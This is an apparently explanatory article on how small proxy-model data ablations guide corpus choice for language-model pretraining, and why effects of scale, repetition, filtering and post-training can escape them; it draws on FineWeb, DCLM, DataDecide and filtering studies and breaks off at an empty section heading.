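# Data effects that small-scale pretraining ablations fail to detect

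## What is a small-scale data ablation?

A small-scale data ablation is an experiment for choosing the text on which to train a large language model. Developers train several small models that differ only in their training text, give them all the same tests, and train the large model on the text that produced the best scores. In machine learning, "ablation" means changing or removing one component of a system while holding the rest fixed, so that any difference in the result should come from that component. Researchers call the small models proxy models because they stand in for a large model that does not exist yet.

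Some properties of a text collection don't change the proxies' scores but still matter a good deal later, when the model is larger, trains for longer, or goes through the further training that turns it into an assistant.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training pushes down the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. For a text of D tokens x₁ to x_D the loss is

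L = −(1/D) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

and a model that gave the true next token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero. The text collection itself is the corpus.

### How developers build a corpus

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how it is then processed. The Olmo 3 models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with the models. Their web text began as 252.6 billion documents.

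During extraction, software stripped the menus and page code from each web page and kept the readable text. Simple filtering rules then removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication removed exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recurred across pages, reducing the count to 9.7 billion.

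Developers usually also apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps only the documents it scores as good enough. They typically train the classifier to distinguish reference texts of their choice from ordinary web pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages as reference texts, while LLaMA's used pages that Wikipedia cites. Some developers add a toxicity filter, which scores text for insults, threats and profanity and removes text with high scores.

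Mixing determines how much of each source goes into the training data. Longpre and colleagues calculate that books made up 16% of GPT-3's training text and 4.5% of LLaMA's. Olmo 3's mixture is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, with the rest mostly mathematical web pages and research papers. Developers can also repeat a source. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and two runs of equal length can differ greatly in their number of epochs. In *It's All Training* (2026), one 600-million-parameter model went through the 9 billion tokens of English Wikipedia about 17 times, while a matching model went through 130 billion tokens of educational PDFs about 1.2 times.

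Nobody can set all these thresholds and proportions from first principles. The direct way to settle them would be to train the full model on each candidate corpus and compare the results. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 high-end GPUs, so comparing twelve corpora at that size would occupy the same machines for a year and a half, and developers usually have well over twelve questions to settle. They train smaller models instead. Even so, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does.

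### One ablation, step by step

A data ablation works like any controlled experiment. *Dolma* (2024) documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens. To test a curation decision, the researchers trained a model on text that reflected it and compared that model with a baseline, holding architecture and training constant. Their models had 1.2 billion parameters and stopped at 150 billion tokens, because training them to completion for every decision would have cost too much.

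FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web corpus from the company Hugging Face, is the best-documented case. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the data by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on random samples of equal size from each version. In each comparison, the models had the same architecture and number of training steps. Tests of filters used about 28 billion training tokens, while some tests of deduplication and the runs that confirmed cumulative gains used 350 billion. For each version, they trained two models on different samples and from different random starting points, then averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

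The scoring uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Penedo and colleagues used eight: CommonSense QA, HellaSwag, OpenBook QA, PIQA, SIQA, WinoGrande, ARC and MMLU. They cover everyday reasoning, school science and, in MMLU's case, exam questions from many academic subjects. The models under test are base models, which have been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. Asking one for "A, B, C or D" may not produce a usable answer, and the two web-trained models in *It's All Training* gave no valid multiple-choice answers until they had further training. Evaluators therefore often count the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

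To choose the eight benchmarks, Penedo and colleagues looked for scores that varied little between samples of the same data, rose steadily during training, and stood above random guessing for 1.7-billion-parameter models. These criteria are sensible, but they exclude tests of any ability that models of this size do not yet have.

The last step is to adopt the winner and move on to the next decision. Through ablations, the FineWeb team found that removing duplicates within each of 96 web snapshots separately gave better models than removing them across all the snapshots at once, which they had assumed would help. Deduplicating across all the snapshots cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens and barely changed the scores, while deduplicating each one separately kept 20 trillion. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the data that survived the first approach was worse than the nine tenths it removed,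 with more advertising and more lists of keywords. The team then tested sixteen new filtering rules and kept three, which together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%, a difference too small to detect by reading sample pages.

### From FineWeb to current practice

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), turned the procedure into a public competition. It supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens and a fixed training recipe at five sizes, from 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. Participants change only the data. Each base model is tested on 53 tasks, and the main summary score, CORE, averages the 22 that give a steady signal in small models. Accuracy is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. On a four-way multiple-choice task, for example, 40%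 correct becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2.

Li and colleagues also checked whether small tests predict larger ones. They took ten ways of curating data and compared the scores of smaller models with those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.84 for the smallest models and 0.98 for those with 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the method within that range, but the larger model was still modest in size, and the scores were averages over the same kind of task. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 2.6 trillion tokens on the resulting corpus, with code and mathematics added. It reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much computation.

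In small tests, Li and colleagues found that mixing Wikipedia, books, research papers and code into their best web data lowered the CORE score from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer who followed that score alone would have trained only on web pages. Li and colleagues still added code and mathematics collections for the long training run, because they wanted a model that was useful for those tasks and their benchmarks mostly measured language understanding.

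Soofi S, a German-English model from a consortium of German institutions, is an example of 2026 practice. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared twelve data mixtures using proxy models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They held the English text fixed and varied the rest, which was about 7% of the total in most cases. They ranked the mixtures on accuracy and bits-per-byte in each language, then averaged each mixture's four ranks. Bits-per-byte is a form of loss that divides the penalty on a text by its length in bytes. Unlike accuracy, it registers small improvements before a model gets any more answers right. The winning mixture combined five kinds of German source. It tied with the runner-up on English accuracy and led by 0.1 percentage points on German accuracy. The final model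 has a different architecture from the proxies and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Droste and colleagues used the result as a basis for its recipe rather than copying the mixture mechanically.

Other teams run much smaller ablations. To set the proportions of its data sources, the Olmo 3 team trained swarms of 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. They fitted a formula that predicts bits-per-byte from the proportions, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average.

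### What a test costs

Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on numbers in the computer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. Some models use only a part of their parameters for any given token, and for those N means the active part.

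A proxy of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens therefore costs 6 × 10⁹ × 25 × 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 1.5e20 in the usual shorthand. Going by the GPU hours that Li and colleagues report for a slightly larger run, that is about 150 hours on a single H100 GPU, or $300 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The rule gives these figures for the runs described so far:

| Run | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | FLOPs | Relative to the 1-billion proxy |
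|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 swarm proxy | 30 million | 3 billion | 5.4e17 | 0.004 |
| Example proxy | 1 billion | 25 billion | 1.5e20 | 1 |
| FineWeb filter test | 1.71 billion | 28 billion | 2.9e20 | 1.9 |
| Soofi S proxy | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.0e21 | 7 |
| DCLM, largest size | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1e22 | 76 |
| Soofi S, final run | 3.2 billion active | 26.7 trillion | 5.1e23 | 3,400 |
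| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1e24 | 7,000 |

Frontier models are larger still, though their developers rarely publish both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), but that total isn't enough to calculate its training compute because N counts only active parameters. As a rough illustration, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8e25 FLOPs, or 120,000 times the compute of the example proxy.

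### Where in training the test stops

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus, is the first of several training stages. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage. Mid-training then continued next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens from a narrower, carefully chosen mixture with much more mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage, on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, extended the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000 and completed the base model.

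Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or a reasoner. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model's probabilities towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, such as those a program can verify as correct. These stages are short compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure for SFT and DPO, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. Most of the behaviour users recognise in a model, including its refusals of harmful requests, takes shape during post-training.

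In a standard ablation, the proxy model goes through a short version of the first stage of pretraining and is then benchmarked as a base model, without further training. Some studies, however, do fine-tune before testing. Ettinger and colleagues briefly applied SFT to models trained on their candidate mid-training mixtures, and Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter models on each task.

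### What the usual test leaves out

Small-scale ablations most obviously leave out large models. The proxies above range from 30 million to 7 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues note that they could not train anything larger.

Small-scale ablations also leave out long training runs, and token counts alone understate the difference. One FineWeb filter test trained its model on about 16 tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model and more than 8,000 per active parameter for Soofi S. A short test on a fresh sample also repeats little or no data, whereas Olmo 3's developers allowed up to seven copies of their best web pages.

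The FineWeb proxies trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, so their scores could not reflect how well a corpus trains a model to use a book or a long report.

Small-scale ablations also don't measure how a model behaves after post-training. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks "without any further instruction tuning or alignment", and suggest that tests closer to how people use these models might be more reliable.

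None of FineWeb's eight benchmarks measures safety, such as whether a model produces abuse or would help with a dangerous request, and Li and colleagues list safety as future work. But Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering increased both toxic output and question-answering scores.

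## How can a small run miss a real effect of the data?

Choosing a corpus with proxy models means assuming that if corpus A produces better small models than corpus B, it will also produce better large ones. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this assumption rank invariance.

Training sets often rank in the same order at small scale as at large scale. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten different training sets and measured their losses on six test sets. Changing the training set affected the losses of 57-million-parameter models in much the same way as those of 760-million-parameter models, which had used 175 times as much compute. With 40-million-parameter models, the agreement stayed high on four test sets but broke down on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

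It fails when the curves for two corpora cross. Loss usually falls with training compute C roughly as

L(C) = E + A/C^α,

where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α set the size of the remainder and how fast it shrinks. If two corpora differ only in A, or only in E, the better one is better at every scale. If they differ in α, or if one has the lower A and the other the lower E, the curves can cross, and a test run before the crossing picks the wrong corpus. Which of these numbers the data changes is still an open question. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which the mixture affects only A, alongside newer work suggesting that it can also affect α. Quality filters can cross over in this way, although the direction varies: larger runs did better with more varied text in *InfoLaw* (2026) and with stricter selection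 in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

A small run can miss a real effect for six reasons, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Cause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-dependent effect | Floor | The small model fails the task almost every time, so a better corpus barely moves its score |
| Scale-dependent effect | Capacity | The small model has too few parameters to learn what the corpus offers |
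| Scale-dependent effect | Run length | The short run ends before it repeats text that the full run will repeat many times |
| Scale-dependent effect | Sampling | The small run uses a sample whose properties differ from those of the whole corpus |
| Stage-dependent effect | Later training | The base models perform alike, and the difference appears only after further training |
| Unmeasured outcome | No test | The small models already differ, but nobody tested for the difference |

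### Scores near zero

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. A better corpus that raises p from 50% to 55% then raises the completion rate from about 0.1% to 0.25%. In a stronger model, the same five-point gain, from 90% to 95%, raises the completion rate from about 35% to 60%.

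On a 500-question test, one of the weaker models would average about half a correct answer and the other just over one. Developers would need about 5,800 questions for the difference between these two models to be twice its typical sampling error, compared with 30 questions for the stronger pair.

A finer score, such as the log probability of a fully correct answer, can reveal the improvement. This score rises by 10 × ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.95 in the weak model and by 10 × ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.54 in the strong one, so the weak model gains more by this measure.

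*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of data ablations, partly supports this. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They measured how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for the 1-billion-parameter model. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was nearly useless for this, but the probability they gave to the correct answer predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, using the small models' probabilities instead of their accuracy didn't help. Predictions there were right more than 80% of the time only when the large models were scored by probability as well, which suggests that even 1 billion parameters was too few for accuracy in mathematics to separate the corpora.

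Khaddaj and colleagues also found that proxies scoring no better than chance on HellaSwag could still have losses that tracked those of the larger models. Ettinger and colleagues built a separate set of tests, Base Easy, for decisions made with models below about 1 billion parameters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that scores on some benchmarks still rise above chance only in models trained with a lot of compute. Researchers dispute how much of that pattern comes from the way the benchmarks are scored.

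### Too few parameters, or too short a run

Changing the score won't reveal an effect if the small model has learned nothing from the extra data. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports an example with very small models first trained on either 12,000 or 36,000 chunks of a music dataset. In the smallest model, the smaller set gave a result 3.1% better. The larger set did better by 3.3% in the next size up and by 6.1% in the largest model, which had about 400,000 parameters. These results illustrate the mechanism but don't show at what size the reversal would occur among models with billions of parameters.

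Smaller models may also learn more slowly. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which examples contributed most to learning at each point in training, and several shifts in which examples contributed most came later in smaller models. One possible reading is that smaller models go through the same phases at a slower pace. If so, a short run could end before a particular kind of text starts to matter.

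A short run can miss the effect of repeated data even when the model is full size. WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, has about 117 million tokens. If it makes up 20% of a 500-million-token run, the model trains on 100 million tokens of it, less than one pass. In an 8-billion-token run with the same share, the model makes nearly 14 passes, and each further pass teaches it less.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the resulting error by looking for the mix of WikiText and FineWeb that gave a 1.17-billion-parameter model the lowest loss on unseen WikiText articles. Runs with a sixteenth of the full run's tokens pointed to a WikiText share 85 percentage points too high. When the researchers also shrank both sources to a sixteenth, the error fell to 10 points. Shrinking the sources keeps the number of passes over each one the same as in the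 full run. If the full run has T tokens, a share h of which come from a source of n tokens, the number of passes is Th/n, which doesn't change when T and n are both divided by 16.

The correction doesn't always help, and with a 30-million-parameter model it increased the error from 25 points to 55. For the larger models, though, the experiment isolates the cause well, because the small and full runs used the same model and differed only in length and repetition.

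Sampling a corpus can also unintentionally reduce duplication. A passage with 100 copies in the full corpus has about one in a random 1% sample, so a test on that sample shows little about the effect of the duplicates.

### Later training and missing tests

A stage-dependent effect is absent or small in the base model and appears after mid-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A larger proxy won't reveal it if the test still stops at the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes post-training the OLMo 2 base model to judge its "adaptation potential". To compare corpora this way, a team would have to post-train a proxy for each one.

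A small run can miss an effect that is already present in the small base model because no one measured the relevant outcome. For example, Longpre and colleagues found that models with 1.5 billion parameters produced more toxic output when their training data had been filtered for quality. The OLMo 2 team kept some benchmarks out of its development decisions and found that its gains mostly carried over to them. This is a good check against tuning a corpus to a few favourite tests, but it can reveal a safety problem only if one of the reserved benchmarks measures safety.

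### Noise and poor tuning

A small run can also give the wrong result by chance, since the random initial weights and the order of the text affect the scores. Magnusson and colleagues repeated their 1-billion-parameter runs three times and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some corpora. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a corpus with a true one-point advantage would score lower in a single comparison more than a third of the time.

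Repeating a small experiment and averaging the results reduces noise, but it does not reveal a scale-dependent effect hidden by one of the six causes in the table. In practice, the two problems are hard to tell apart. The 150-million-parameter models in DataDecide ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell how many of the errors were true crossovers. A high share of correct pairs also does not ensure a good choice, because it ignores the size of each mistake. In a re-analysis of the same models, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) found that this share never guaranteed a corpus within one point of the best.

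Poor tuning is another source of error. Developers set a model's hyperparameters before training, and the most important is the learning rate η, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Ablations normally use the same η for every corpus so that the comparison is fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it isn't fair, because the best η depends on the data and developers will tune it for the final model anyway. They approximate the change in test loss after one update as

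Δℓ ≈ −ηa + ½η²b,

where a measures how well the direction learned from the corpus matches the test text, and b reflects the curvature of the loss. A corpus with a higher a gives the better result at a small η, but if its b is also higher, it falls behind once η exceeds 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂).

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of the DCLM corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Across 23 corpora, the rank correlation between small models and a tuned larger one was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. They never repeated data in these runs, so their remedy of lowering the learning rate does not address the repetition problem.

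Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the poor reputation of small experiments to too little hyperparameter tuning. They trained models from 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, trying more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They fitted a loss curve to the models of up to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on the larger ones. They found no regular curve with 4 configurations per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

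Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical, because a single 1-billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. As a test, Lourie and colleagues revisited the question of where to place one component of the network, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer using as much compute as a handful of 1-billion-parameter runs.

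### Why changing the data is harder than changing the model

Lourie and colleagues recommend their method for research on models but warn that it probably won't carry over to research on data. The method compares models by loss, so it works only if models with equal loss have similar abilities.

The main evidence for that correspondence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. Using more than 6,000 saved models, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same corpus fell close to a single curve, whatever their size, and even when they had very different architectures, such as Llama and Mamba. Models trained on another corpus fell on another curve. These are their results for models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens:

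| Corpus | Model | Loss on general text | Loss on benchmark answers | MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages from FineWeb, C4 is an older web corpus, and the Pile, used here without its copyrighted parts, mixes many sources. The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74. Nearly all of that gap comes from MMLU, and the gap on the other four benchmarks averages about 0.15. A developer who chose data by loss on general text would pick the Pile and get a model much worse at the benchmark questions than one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

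The correspondence is empirical and has some exceptions. A few models that shared parameters between their input and output layers deviated from the curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a method of growing a network during training that changes the relationship. Lourie and colleagues trained only on FineWeb-Edu, so their warning about data is based on this earlier work.

The warning applies most directly to ablations that rank corpora by loss on general text. Benchmark accuracy avoids this problem, but small models can score near chance, so loss on correct answers is a useful compromise. The 80% success rate in DataDecide also shows that small-scale data experiments are useful for ordinary multiple-choice tests.

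### Effects that fade as models grow

The opposite error is to adopt a corpus for a benefit that a larger model or a longer run won't have. In the WikiText experiment, for example, a very high share of curated text did work best in the short run. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) considers whether to train on documents or keep them in a store that the model can search. Searching helped 30-million-parameter models most, and the gain had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters.

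Sometimes only part of a small run's finding holds at larger scale. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), models learned about cause and effect in invented worlds from two different mixes of training text. From 25 million to 1 billion parameters, the average effect shrank 4.4-fold with one mix and 2.3-fold with the other. The mixes still differed at the larger size, where the model got causes backwards in 14 of 44 worlds with one mix and 3 of 50 with the other. But of the 17 worlds where the small model got causes backwards, the large model did so in only 6, about as many as expected by chance.

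An effect that seems to shrink with model size may instead be wearing off earlier in training. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trained tiny models on synthetic data and then on Wikipedia text. After 10,000 steps on Wikipedia, the advantage in perplexity (a measure derived from loss) from training on synthetic data first was 1.25 points at 150,000 parameters and only 0.20 at 3.4 million. But the larger model's advantage had peaked at 3.56 points after 1,000 steps, while the smaller model's had peaked at 1.44 points after 5,000.

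## Does the best filter change as training runs grow?

A strict quality filter raises the average quality of a corpus but leaves less text in it. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered corpus from the DataComp-LM project, keeps about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in the project's raw pool. A 28-billion-token filter test like FineWeb's would use less than 1% of those 3.8 trillion tokens and repeat almost nothing, so it would measure the benefit of better text but not the effect of having less of it. A 27-trillion-token run like Soofi S's would have to go through the corpus about seven times. At that length, the choice of filter depends on whether a model learns more from a seventh pass over good text or from new text of lower quality.

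### What repetition costs

Too strict a filter can hurt performance even when it doesn't lead to extra repetition of the data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on six versions of Common Crawl, using filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. Gao drew more raw text for the stricter filters, so every version was 40 gigabytes. As the filter tightened, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Gao suspects Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimise for it. The classifier's score was a proxy for quality, and the strictest settings favoured text that resembled its reference pages over good text of other kinds. A small ablation can catch this problem, as Gao's did, but only if developers try several thresholds.

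Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the cost of repetition itself in about 400 runs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained on 178 billion different tokens. If a run has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, their formula gives its worth in fresh tokens as

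D′ = U + Uk(1 − e^(−R/k)),

where k is about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16. The seven passes in the example above would be worth almost six, which is a modest price for better text.

That formula uses one value of k for every model. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the extra loss from repetition grows with the number of passes and shrinks as unique text per parameter increases. Repeating the same corpus therefore adds more loss for a larger model.

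Repeating text does less harm when the rest of the mixture is new. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, models could use a scarce source 15 to 20 times when the rest of their training text was new. When the scarce source was web text that had passed a quality filter, the best threshold loosened as runs grew longer. The top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. Loss was measured on the classifier's own reference text, which should have favoured the strict filters.

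An outright reversal had already appeared in models that match images with captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, started from 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that kept the best 10%. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks than the one trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher. Among different filtering thresholds, keeping the top 10% or 20% worked best at 32 million samples and keeping the top 40% worked worst, but this order was reversed at 640 million.

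Goyal and colleagues explain this with a half-life. Each repeat of a sample teaches the model less, at a rate that differs between good and bad data. By their estimates, the best tenth of the pool became less useful than the fourth-best tenth after four passes. These numbers don't apply directly to language models, because an image-caption model learns by comparing samples with one another. A pool of n samples offers about n² comparisons, so a larger pool might delay the reversal considerably.

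### Unfiltered Common Crawl against five filters

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether any filter beats no filter when compute is unlimited. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and applied five filters from that project.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
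| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the raw sample and on each filtered version, trying many run lengths to find the lowest loss each dataset could produce. They averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of synthetic educational text). All three are cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so the choice of test text gave the unfiltered sample no obvious advantage.

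For a 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes through the data. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filters, and it did so earlier in larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss, 3.37, on unfiltered text. As compute increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst of the six datasets to the best.

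The comparison with DCLM-Baseline used only 14 million of its tokens, which is very little text for a model of any size. When Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, the unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and a long enough run.

They then enlarged the sample and compared it with RefinedWeb alone. They defined the crossing strictly, as the point where the unfiltered run beats the best loss that RefinedWeb reaches at any run length. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the crossing came after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens (roughly 0.7 billion training tokens), three passes over 2 billion (6 billion) and ten passes over 10 billion (100 billion). A pool 15 times larger needed a run about 150 times longer. With 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but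 never on the largest. The crossing again came earlier with a bigger model, so the effect depends on model size as well as run length.

### Why large models can absorb junk

To find out how bad the extra text could be, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words. The other was new Common Crawl documents with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample.

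Random strings and shuffled documents both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, the random strings did little damage, and the shuffled documents helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, every model trained with shuffled text beat the one trained without it, except the model with the most shuffled text, which was still improving when its run ended. Shuffled documents still contain information, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France keeps "France" and "Paris" close together. These documents were also absent from the original sample. The gain disappeared for the first word of a document, where a model cannot tell whether the text ahead is scrambled.

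A small mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose that the data come from several tasks with inputs that don't overlap, and that the model is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can represent at most r independent patterns. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ are the strengths of the patterns in the data, the lowest possible error is

noise + σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_ρ.

Suppose the data has two useful patterns, with σ² of 4 and 1, and a junk pattern with σ² of 2. A rank-2 model does best by fitting the patterns with σ² of 4 and 2, so the junk displaces the weaker useful pattern. A rank-3 model fits all three, so the junk does no harm. The proof covers a linear model with unlimited data, so it is only an analogy for real language models. It also explains why junk stops hurting but not why shuffled documents help.

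False statements are different because a model that trains on enough of them will learn them. Mohri and colleagues show in a second simple model that a filter improves the answer to a question only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Very strict filters can fail that test by removing nearly everything on a subject. In a brief check, Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge Common Crawl documents that matched MMLU questions. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, and results in the other three subjects were similar or better. Four subjects are too few to show that falsehoods are rare across the web, but the results fit the finding that raw text did no lasting harm to the loss.

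### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They extrapolated from the measured crossings once with 600 training tokens per parameter and once with four passes over the pool, and got nearly the same figure both times. That figure is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs they estimate for the largest training run to date.

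The two methods give similar compute estimates but imply very different runs. By the rule C = 6ND, the first implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 passes over the pool, and the second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the largest pool had 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the full pool. Some of the crossings were extrapolated from runs that had stopped too early. The points lie very close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but that is weak evidence that the trend will hold over another nine orders of magnitude in compute.

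The experiments also differ from current practice in ways that could move the crossing. Unlike Soofi S, the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. They also had no mid-training or post-training. A random sample of 670 million tokens contains far fewer duplicates than all of Common Crawl, and the pool predates 2023, so it has little AI-generated text.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that it relies mostly on loss. Mohri and colleagues also tested three easy benchmarks, PIQA, ARC-Easy and SIQA, and found roughly the same trends with much more noise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss on general text can score very differently on MMLU, so an unfiltered corpus might give lower average loss than a filtered one and still produce a model that answers fewer exam questions correctly.

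Filtering remains worthwhile when compute is limited, as Mohri and colleagues say, and by their projection compute has been limited in every training run so far. For a developer today, the useful part of their result is that the best filter becomes looser as models and training runs grow relative to the supply of text.

### Repeating the good text

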